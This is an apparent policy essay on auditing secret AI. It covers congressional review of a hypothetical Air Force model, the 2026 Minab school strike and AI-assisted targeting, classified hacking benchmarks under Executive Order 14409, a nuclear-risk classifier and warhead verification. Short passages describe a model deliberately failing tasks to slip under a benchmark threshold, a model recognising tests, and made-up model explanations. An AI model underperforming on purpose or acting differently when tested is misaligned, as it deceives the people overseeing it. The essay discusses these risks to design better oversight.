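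A version built on a language model could produce written reasons worth reading for leads, but Deeks warned that they might be made up. CIA officers could also write false accounts, but the staff could sometimes compare an interrogator's cable with a doctor's. A second explanation from the same model would not be independent evidence.

The staff would therefore need to run the right version of Gannet again on the same picture with the trees edited out. This would answer the sort of question that the CIA called unknowable. A learned system is easier to audit than a secret prison in this respect, because nobody can repeat an interrogation without the coercion and compare the results.

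But auditors can examine the right version only if somebody kept it. Panetta ordered CIA staff on 1 May 2009 to preserve records of the detention programme. A similar order for Gannet would have to cover each version's weights, instructions and supporting software, and the footage it scored. The order would also have to come early. The Senate study began seven years after the CIA took custody of its first detainee, and a contractor that retrained Gannet monthly would produce 84 versions in that time.

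It would also be safer for the committee to test Gannet on its own machines in its own secure rooms. On a network like RDINet, Air Force employees could see which pictures the staff had tried, and the contractor could train Gannet's next version on them. If the Air Force refused to let the committee use its own machines, the two sides should at least sign an agreement beforehand on who could monitor the tests and how they would handle a suspected breach.

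### Technical staff for Congress

Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. In 1988 the office published a study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile defence system. The office concluded that there was a significant probability that software errors would cause the system to fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. Its staff had worked with classified information, and the Pentagon's security review kept parts of the study out of the published version.

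Some members of Congress have proposed reviving the office. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, in a study Congress had requested, instead recommended expanding the technical work of existing support agencies and creating a small office for a congressional science and technology adviser. The largest of those agencies, GAO, would still have trouble getting access to a CIA tool. Deeks's joint committee on AI would have its own permanent experts, but Congress would first have to create it.

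Two existing arrangements are cheaper. The Senate intelligence committee has used a group of cleared outside scientists, its Technical Advisory Group, since the 1990s. They could design a test of Gannet but might not have months to run it. Fellowships such as TechCongress place technologists in congressional offices, usually for about a year, so a fellow who waited six months for a clearance would have only about six months left to use it.

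Permanent staff would probably be more useful. The core team for the detention study had four people, and a similar number of engineers and statisticians could serve both the intelligence and armed services committees. They would need clearances, secure computers and an understanding with the agencies that access to a model includes its weights. They should also work for both parties. According to Chambliss and colleagues, Brennan described the detention study as a "prosecutor's brief", and that criticism was easier to make because one party's staff had written it. If members of either party doubted a result about Gannet, they could ask the same engineers to rerun the test with different pictures.

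## Congress and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Within two weeks, members of Congress had asked the Pentagon whether AI helped choose the target. The Senate staff who studied CIA detention had six million pages of records, but the members asking about Minab had not received the military's own investigation by mid-July. The Pentagon still hadn't published it in late October.

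### The evidence about the strike

A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and concluded that the US had hit the school with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. NPR reported at least 165 deaths in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. In March, American senators had used 168 as the total for children and adults, so some of the variation may come from confusing the number of children with the total.

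The building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The school also had an official website.

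The American military apparently never updated its target records to show that the site had become a school. Bloomberg's sources said the military still listed it as an IRGC facility, while one person told the Washington Post that officials had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. An analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the note in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the site several more times, but no one updated the database. Senators summarised these press reports in a July letter, which the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) published. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs the older target database, MIDB, and its delayed replacement, MARS. The agency's spokesperson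 did not directly address the flaws when Bloomberg asked about them, according to The Decoder.

CNN's sources also said in July that the military had warnings that its target information was old. Two of the sources said senior commanders ignored the warnings out of "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the target lists at the start of the war (Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026)).

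The satellite images are public, but the accounts of the note, the databases and the warnings come mostly from anonymous officials. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. As of late September, the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

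### Two systems called Maven

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Maven programme detects objects in imagery. Commanders use Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine those detections with other intelligence and review possible targets. Press accounts often confuse the two. Futurism, for example, attributes the Smart System to the geospatial agency.

The difference matters because the reported mistake was an old database entry, and the agency's image models could have been working perfectly. A test of Gannet on pictures with known answers would not reveal this kind of fault, because it would not use the database. The inspectors general's evaluation, finished 18 days before the strike, concerned the agency's Maven, so it probably offers little evidence about how the Smart System recommends targets.

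*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The system's role in this strike is less certain. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the military's internal review, said the system included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

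Even less is public about Claude, the Anthropic language model that worked with the Smart System at the time. The New York Times' sources said the two together identified "points of interest" for intelligence officers. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but Claude did not draw up lists of targets. Both statements could be true if Claude summarised or ranked sites already on a list. None of these sources described anything Claude had produced about the school.

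### What Congress asked for and what it received

On 11 March, 46 senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask, "Were AI tools used in planning or executing these strikes?" (Office of Sen. Peters, 2026). They also asked how people checked AI-generated targets across the war and requested a copy of the procedures. They set a deadline of 18 March and copied the letter to the Pentagon's inspector general. The next day, more than 120 House Democrats, led by Jacobs, Ansari and Crow, asked whether the military had relied on AI, and on the Maven Smart System in particular, to pick out the school. They also asked whether a person had checked that the target was accurate, Common Dreams reported.

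These were reasonable questions, but the Pentagon could have answered yes to all of them without revealing much, because its policy already requires humans to select every target. Congress would also have needed to know what the human saw and how long they spent reviewing each target.

At that point Congress had only Hegseth's public statement that the military was investigating. On 13 March he announced a formal command investigation under a general from outside CENTCOM (WFMD), but the general reported to Cooper, whose command had planned the attack. About a month after the strike, the Pentagon sent the House members a reply that they called "completely unacceptable", and they said Hegseth was refusing to answer questions from Congress (Office of Rep. Jason Crow).

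The investigator reportedly submitted the findings in April, but Congress did not receive them. An official told CNN that the military needed to investigate further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In May Cooper testified that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The images of the fence seem to contradict this, although a base next door could still have complicated the inquiry. On 24 June President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

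Also in June, inspectors general began a review of the war. They can demand records that the senators could only request, though Hegseth could use his veto over the Pentagon's inspector general. By early July, the Pentagon's inspector general had separately reported that the administration had defunded civilian-protection programmes that Congress had required by law, according to *Crow, Warren Demand Answers on Dismantling of Civilian Protections by Defense Department* (2026), from Rep. Jason Crow's office. The inspector general's report gave Congress official evidence about the Pentagon's safeguards but could not replace the investigation of the strike.

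On 13 July, 25 senators wrote that Congress still had not received the investigation or its findings. They asked for the complete, unredacted investigation, an unclassified version, a plan to prevent another such strike, and a briefing, all within a week. A Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was "ongoing" and that there was nothing to announce. The letter mentioned databases, staffing and "technical safeguards" but not AI, so the Pentagon could have met all four requests without handing over any records from the Smart System, unless the investigator had included them.

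Every senator who signed either letter was a Democrat or an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. They were in the minority, so they could not issue a subpoena on their own. Senators also put a provision in the annual defence authorisation bill that would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he submitted unredacted investigations of civilian harm, including the one on Minab.

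On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for the investigation's status and a release date by 26 October. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections. Common Dreams also covered the plan in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date. Two weeks after the elections, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) still relied on "the available evidence" to judge whether the strike broke the laws of war. The UN mission had already found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The US government says it never intentionally targets civilians.

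### The records an auditor would need

AI could have contributed to the strike in several ways. The software might have proposed the school as a target, or moved it up a list that people had written. A language model might have summarised the site's file and left out the file's age. Or the only problem might have been that the software produced targets faster than people could check them. An auditor could tell these possibilities apart with six kinds of record.

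| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The target list as first generated, with every later edit | Whether the software or a person put the school on the list |
| The exact versions of the software and models, with their instructions and settings | Whether a rerun gives the same recommendation |
| All the data on the site, with dates of collection and review | Whether the 2019 note, or the age of the file, ever reached the software |
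| The ranking and warnings on the operator's screen | Whether the operator could see that the information was old |
| The times when each reviewer opened and approved the target | How much checking took place |
| The same records for comparable targets | Whether the school got unusual treatment |

With the first four, the auditor could rerun the recommendation, once with the file as it stood in February and once with the 2019 note added. If the school dropped off the list the second time, the missing note mattered. If it stayed, the software would have recommended the site even with a note identifying it as a school.

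She would have to repeat the test many times with a language model, because it can respond differently to the same request. Suppose the file carried a warning that its information dated from 2013. If the model's summary omitted the warning in 60 of 100 runs, the model would often have left out something the reviewer needed to know. If the warning appeared in all 100 summaries, she would look more closely at the people who read them.

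Nobody can run these tests on today's Smart System. CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to it after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg. The Pentagon has also since moved Maven off Anthropic's models. An auditor would need a copy of the system as it was on 28 February, and it is unclear whether anyone kept one.

Although review times are easier to store, they are also easier to misread. A log might show that an officer had the school's file open for three minutes, but not whether he read it. To find out, investigators would have to interview him, which the Senate staff could not do with CIA interrogators.

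Comparable targets would help an auditor judge whether the speed of review mattered. Suppose 40 other sites on the list had also changed use since their entries were last updated, and reviewers caught 18 of the errors at the 20 sites where they spent at least an hour each, but only 4 at the 20 where they spent under five minutes. That would be good evidence that haste let mistakes through, though reviewers might have spent longer on sites that already looked doubtful. To find out whether the software caused the haste, the auditor would also need targets that planners had chosen without it.

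### Old data or too little time

Former military officials and sources familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans for the strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Officials also described it to The New York Times as a common and sometimes devastating human error. This view is plausible because the wrong entry had been in the database for about a decade, and a planner with a paper map could have made the same mistake. Lawfare cites earlier American strikes that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in Afghanistan in 2021. These cases show that the military can make such mistakes without a system like Claude, but they don't show that AI played no part in this one.

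Defense One (2026) argues that the strike indicates Maven lets targeting move faster than humans can validate it. Cooper had said AI let his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. The military reported hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the school beforehand, and linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

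Both explanations can be true, since a school can be put on a target list because of old data and stay there because officials are rushing. But most of the evidence for haste concerns decisions by people. If checking a target took two hours, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or a week's work for 50 analysts. The administration had spent weeks planning the war, according to the July letter, so it could have checked every target if it had assigned the staff and settled the list early enough. If CNN's sources are right, commanders also had a warning and chose not to wait. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats using outdated intelligence as itself a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require.

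Old data is therefore the best-supported explanation for why the school was on the list. The Smart System may have made the error harder to catch, by letting people prepare so many targets at once and by leading them to trust the list more than they should have. Bloomberg's sources support the second point, but without the review logs nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much either one mattered.

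Software might also have caught the mistake. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target files with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Since the strike, the Pentagon has made similar changes to the Smart System, which can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a person has to act on each flag. If commanders did bypass warnings in February, they could bypass these flags too. An inspector general could check for this by counting how many flagged targets CENTCOM has approved since then without a fresh review.

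## The classified tests of frontier models under Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. The announcement led to Executive Order 14409, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The order set up classified government tests of how well commercial models can hack.

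### What the order provides

The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a standard set of tasks that measures the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, lead the work. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the head of CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Only hacking ability counts under the White House's text, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

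The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners might be banks or power companies, which could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before criminals get access to it.

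The 30 days therefore come before the partners get access, and the order doesn't specify how long the partners have the model before its public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners such as power companies on 1 October and release it to everyone on 1 November, the NSA could begin testing around 1 September.

The order doesn't define "access", which could mean white-box or only black-box access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and earlier safety tests. It also notes that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work.

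The order does not let the NSA block a model because of its score. It expressly rules out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence this way anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow one.

### A framework that only participants can read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. Several senators wrote to the administration the same day asking for information about it. On 4 August officials presented the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish it.

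The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, though an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

Some of the framework's contents leaked anyway. According to the sources for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering adding them. There is a good argument for doing so, because if someone finds a danger after release, a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights that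 people have already copied.

The secrecy may also reduce the number of models the government gets to test. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes worries that companies outside the briefing won't volunteer for a process they know little about. The NSA has said it wants access to all models.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often challenges the executive branch in court, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued four offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director. In its own account, it complains that the executive branch is choosing which customers get early access with no oversight from Congress or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right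 also asked for the framework to be published (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

By 15 September the government had sent Protect Democracy 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, received copies and wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework "very partly". The two sides then narrowed the request to the most important records. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, even in redacted form. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of them.

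| What the government withheld | Pages | Date | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privilege |
| A draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

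The national security ground applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what officials said in August. Part of the document may have been classified all along, or officials may have classified it later. The rules allow that even after someone has requested a record, provided a senior official takes responsibility. The government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage", which matches neither the Secret nor the Top Secret standard and so doesn't reveal the level. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

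### How voluntary the tests are

The first message about trusted partners was sent more than five weeks before the framework was finished, so the government was already clearing partners without it.

The government had also shown that it could take a model off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The decision apparently followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. In July the administration gave "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report that the Center for American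 Progress quotes.

The Center for American Progress concludes that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it distrusts an administration that was also fighting Anthropic in court over its Pentagon contract. The Center seems right about the pressure on companies, though two cases from June don't show what would happen to a developer that declined a test today.

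Pressure probably lets the NSA test more models than it could if companies felt free to refuse. But a developer that fears a ban has more reason to make its model look weak in the test, and one that receives an unfair score may be unable to contest it without seeing the questions.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on what Trump now calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to four layers of control, one of which is an independent external auditor or evaluator. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. The auditors would check whether a company's own controls work, much as the evaluators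 now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI do, so somebody else would have to check the NSA's benchmark.

### The civilian testing centre

The government already tested new models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. On 5 May 2026 the administration announced that several more leading developers had signed voluntary agreements with CAISI, as the accounting firm EY noted in a summary of the order.

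The May agreements allow testing in classified environments. A cleared expert may know a dangerous technique that she cannot type into a company's ordinary website, because the company's staff could read it. In a secure facility, she can test whether the model can describe the technique, either unaided or with hints, without revealing it to anyone who lacks a clearance.

The order gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role and leaves the decision to the NSA. The NSA knows far more about hacking, but it also has an interest in the result, because the hacking skill that makes a model dangerous in public hands would make it valuable to an agency that spies on foreign networks. CAISI has no such use for the models it tests. Three days after signing the order, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff.

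CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI cover access both before and after a model's release, whereas the order's 30 days end before even the trusted partners have the model. An evaluator who can return six months later can test the updated version and investigate problems users have reported. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not require public transparency or cover every leading developer, so outsiders were poorly informed even before the NSA took over.

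### Turning nuclear secrets into a filter

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, is probably the best public example of cleared experts improving a commercial model. In 2024, NNSA staff began checking whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The two organisations then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) describes the classifier.

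Neither Anthropic nor NNSA could write the rules alone. Anthropic's engineers didn't know which innocent-looking questions would matter to a weapon designer, and NNSA's experts couldn't just tell them, because much of the explanation is secret. NNSA therefore drew up a list of warning signs that separate weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on several hundred invented prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%.

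These results are good, but the test was easy. People who write worrying prompts with the warning signs in mind will tend to include those signs, while a real proliferator might avoid them. The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 100 of the prompts were harmless and the classifier flagged none, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would produce 30,000 false flags in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

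The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on real conversations. It flagged people who were only discussing news from the Middle East, and Anthropic had to look at related conversations together to recognise these as harmless. It also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

The NSA could copy this method by giving developers a list of signs that a user is preparing a serious cyberattack, while keeping its own techniques and benchmark secret. Developers could measure how often a filter based on the list raised false alarms, but they would have a harder time noticing a sign that the NSA had left out. The public could not examine the list.

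### Whether the benchmark should be secret

There are two strong reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. A realistic task might involve a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, or a technique the NSA uses, and publishing the benchmark could reveal it to attackers. A published test also stops measuring hacking ability accurately once developers train on it. If a model can solve 40 of 100 hacking tasks and the solutions to 30 others get into its training data, it may score 70 without having become any better at attacking an unfamiliar network.

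Keeping the threshold secret also makes it harder for developers to avoid the designation, which some might want to do because it brings delay and attention. If the threshold were publicly known to be 60 tasks, a developer could train a model to fail a few so that it passed only 59. But secrecy makes it difficult for companies to plan, because they want to know early whether a model they are building is likely to be covered.

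The main objection is that nobody outside the government can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA's director has the authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. This concentrates power and leaves no outside party with the expertise to notice an error.

These tests are easy to get wrong. A model's score depends on the tools it can use, how many attempts it gets and how long it may work, so a team that gave a dangerous model poor tools could place it below the threshold. A small benchmark is also imprecise. If a model solves 27 of 50 tasks, its success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 67%, so it would be unclear whether the model passed a threshold of 60%. An outside statistician would need to know the number of tasks to spot this problem.

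The reasons for secrecy apply to the tasks and answers, and perhaps to the threshold. They are much weaker for the number of tasks, the rules for running them and the way the NSA handles uncertainty. The agency could publish these, along with old tasks that involve weaknesses everyone has since fixed. The reasons don't apply at all to the criteria for choosing trusted partners, since an attacker learns little from a rule that a water company must have a security team. The partners' names are more sensitive, because the government says it derived them from confidential customer lists.

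Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework's secrecy also stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute might not get the chance to examine American models for problems the NSA missed.

### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon designate some federally funded research and development centres as assessors, who could give a second opinion without the benchmark being published. Universities, nonprofits and companies run these centres under long-term agreements with a government sponsor, and many have cleared staff and secure buildings. The proposal names four centres, at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. They would act as intermediaries between developers and agencies, and the agencies would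 still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what the partners do.

The centres should be fairly independent of the AI companies. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, and they gain nothing if a model is not designated. Their engineers might still hope for better-paid jobs at those companies, but so might government testers.

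Their independence from the government is much weaker. The Federation of American Scientists counts their working relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage, and these do save time on clearances and contracts. But the NSA sponsors the centre the Federation names at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Federal rules require such centres to be objective and independent, yet the sponsor reviews the arrangement at least every five years and can let it end. Such work can also end quickly, as it did in 2025 when the Pentagon's test office lost its support contract with the same institute.

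A centre that used the NSA's tasks and tools would also repeat the NSA's mistakes. Suppose the NSA and the centre each miss one dangerous model in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss only one dangerous model in a hundred. If both run the same flawed tasks in the same way, they will miss nearly the same models, and the centre's tests will add very little.

The proposal compares its scheme to FedRAMP, the government's process for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and officials decide whether to authorise it. The comparison helps to explain the division of labour, but FedRAMP's assessors work from published security requirements, so a cloud company can publicly dispute one it thinks is foolish. Because the order's tests are classified, the assessor would be almost the only outsider able to dispute them, and the agency it disagreed with might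 also be its sponsor.

These problems seem fixable. A centre could write some of its own tasks and test a model before learning the NSA's score. The government could choose a centre whose sponsor has no part in the benchmark. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories are also federally funded research centres, and NNSA's work with Anthropic has given some of their staff experience with a commercial model. A law could require the NSA to report any disagreement with the centre to the intelligence committees. Without that requirement, the director could overrule the centre without anyone else finding out.

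### After the 30 days

Suppose the Air Force builds a new version of Gannet on a commercial language model that the NSA tested in September. The contractor trains the model further on classified reports, makes it refuse orders less often, connects it to a target database and gives it new instructions, so by December the Air Force has a system that the NSA has never tested.

The September score would measure a model's ability to break into a network, which has little to do with whether it mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher or leaves the age of a file out of its summary. A low score might reassure the public about criminals using the model, but it would be no evidence that Gannet is accurate.

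The score might no longer be accurate even as a measure of hacking ability. If the September version solved 35 of 100 tasks and refused 40, a version that never refused could solve as many as 75. The NSA could avoid this underestimate by testing a copy without the safeguards, but the order doesn't require developers to provide one. Further training might also improve the model's hacking skills, especially if the classified reports described cyber operations.

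A month is also too short to find rare faults. If testers ran a model 10,000 times without a serious failure, they could be fairly confident that it fails less than 0.03% of the time. A military system that handled a million requests a month could still fail up to 300 times in that month. The true figure could be higher if the model recognised the tests.

Somebody would therefore have to test the Air Force's version again, but the order doesn't assign anyone to do it. NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but each agency still needs people who can check this. The Pentagon's test office could do the testing if it put Gannet on its list. CAISI has experience with the original model and could run both versions on the same tasks to see what the contractor had changed, but only if the Air Force chose to hand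 over its copy.

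## Inspecting a nuclear warhead without seeing its design

The testers and auditors of classified AI could, at least in principle, get clearances from the government whose secrets they examined, but a foreign arms inspector never will. An American inspector at a Russian warhead plant would have to confirm that an object was a real nuclear weapon without learning anything about its design. Physicists have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and some of their devices come close to solving it in the laboratory. Governments might be able to adapt these methods to a secret model like Gannet.

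### What treaties have counted

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, took effect in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Each country told the other how many warheads its missiles carried and where the missiles were, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, the hosts covered the objects in its nose, and the inspectors counted the covered objects.

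New START inspectors didn't have to prove that the objects they counted as warheads were real, because a country gains nothing by using up its own quota on dummies. A treaty on dismantling warheads would reverse that incentive, since the owner could hand over a dummy and keep the weapon. New START avoided this problem by leaving out stored, short-range and retired warheads, as Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. No state has yet tried to confirm that warheads were dismantled under an agreement with another state.

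Inspectors have used radiation measurements for easier tasks. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

This kind of inspection has a good record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty. But inspectors need permission to visit. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*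 (2026), Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

### Attributes, templates and information barriers

One of the two main ways to check a warhead is an attribute test, which checks whether an object has agreed, unclassified properties, such as at least two kilograms of plutonium. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides have set the thresholds, the host knows exactly what cheating will go unnoticed. If the real component contained four kilograms of plutonium, the host could remove nearly half of it and still pass.

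A template comparison checks whether an object matches a reference warhead that the inspector trusts. It can distinguish one type of warhead from another and detect missing plutonium. But it needs detailed radiation measurements, which would reveal the design to anyone who saw them.

The usual answer is an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that an inspector could rig the equipment to steal secrets, and the host, who owns the weapon, could rig it to pass a harmless object. The host therefore has to certify that the equipment leaks nothing, and the inspector has to authenticate it, which means confirming that its results are genuine. Doing both is hard because the host won't want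 the equipment to leave the site after it has measured a warhead, but the inspector can't fully trust equipment that the host has kept.

Two international projects tried to build such equipment. In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on ways for the agency to check plutonium from dismantled weapons. They built prototypes that kept the measurements behind a barrier. According to Glaser and colleagues, the system confirmed only that plutonium was present, that its mass met a minimum, and that its mix of isotopes was within limits. An object that had not come from a warhead could therefore pass. The two governments never put the system into use.

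Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain could not lawfully show it a weapon's design. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and British experts inspecting a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt. The two countries also designed an information barrier, which measured gamma rays from plutonium and showed a red or green light. Joint design helped both sides understand the equipment, but it could not prove that the host had not tampered with a particular unit while keeping it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) still describes this kind of check, called authentication, as an open problem.

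Modern electronics make this problem worse. A chip can contain millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, too small to check by X-ray, so nobody can be sure that it has no hidden functions. As a partial remedy, the inspectors can supply ten copies of the equipment, and the host chooses eight to take apart and keeps two for the inspection. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)] for n copies, or about 2% for ten, which is the chance that both remaining copies are bad if the inspectors doctored exactly two. A single doctored copy would be among the remaining two one time in five, so the host would also have to compare the results from the two.

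### A measurement with a known answer

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed never recording the secret measurement. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

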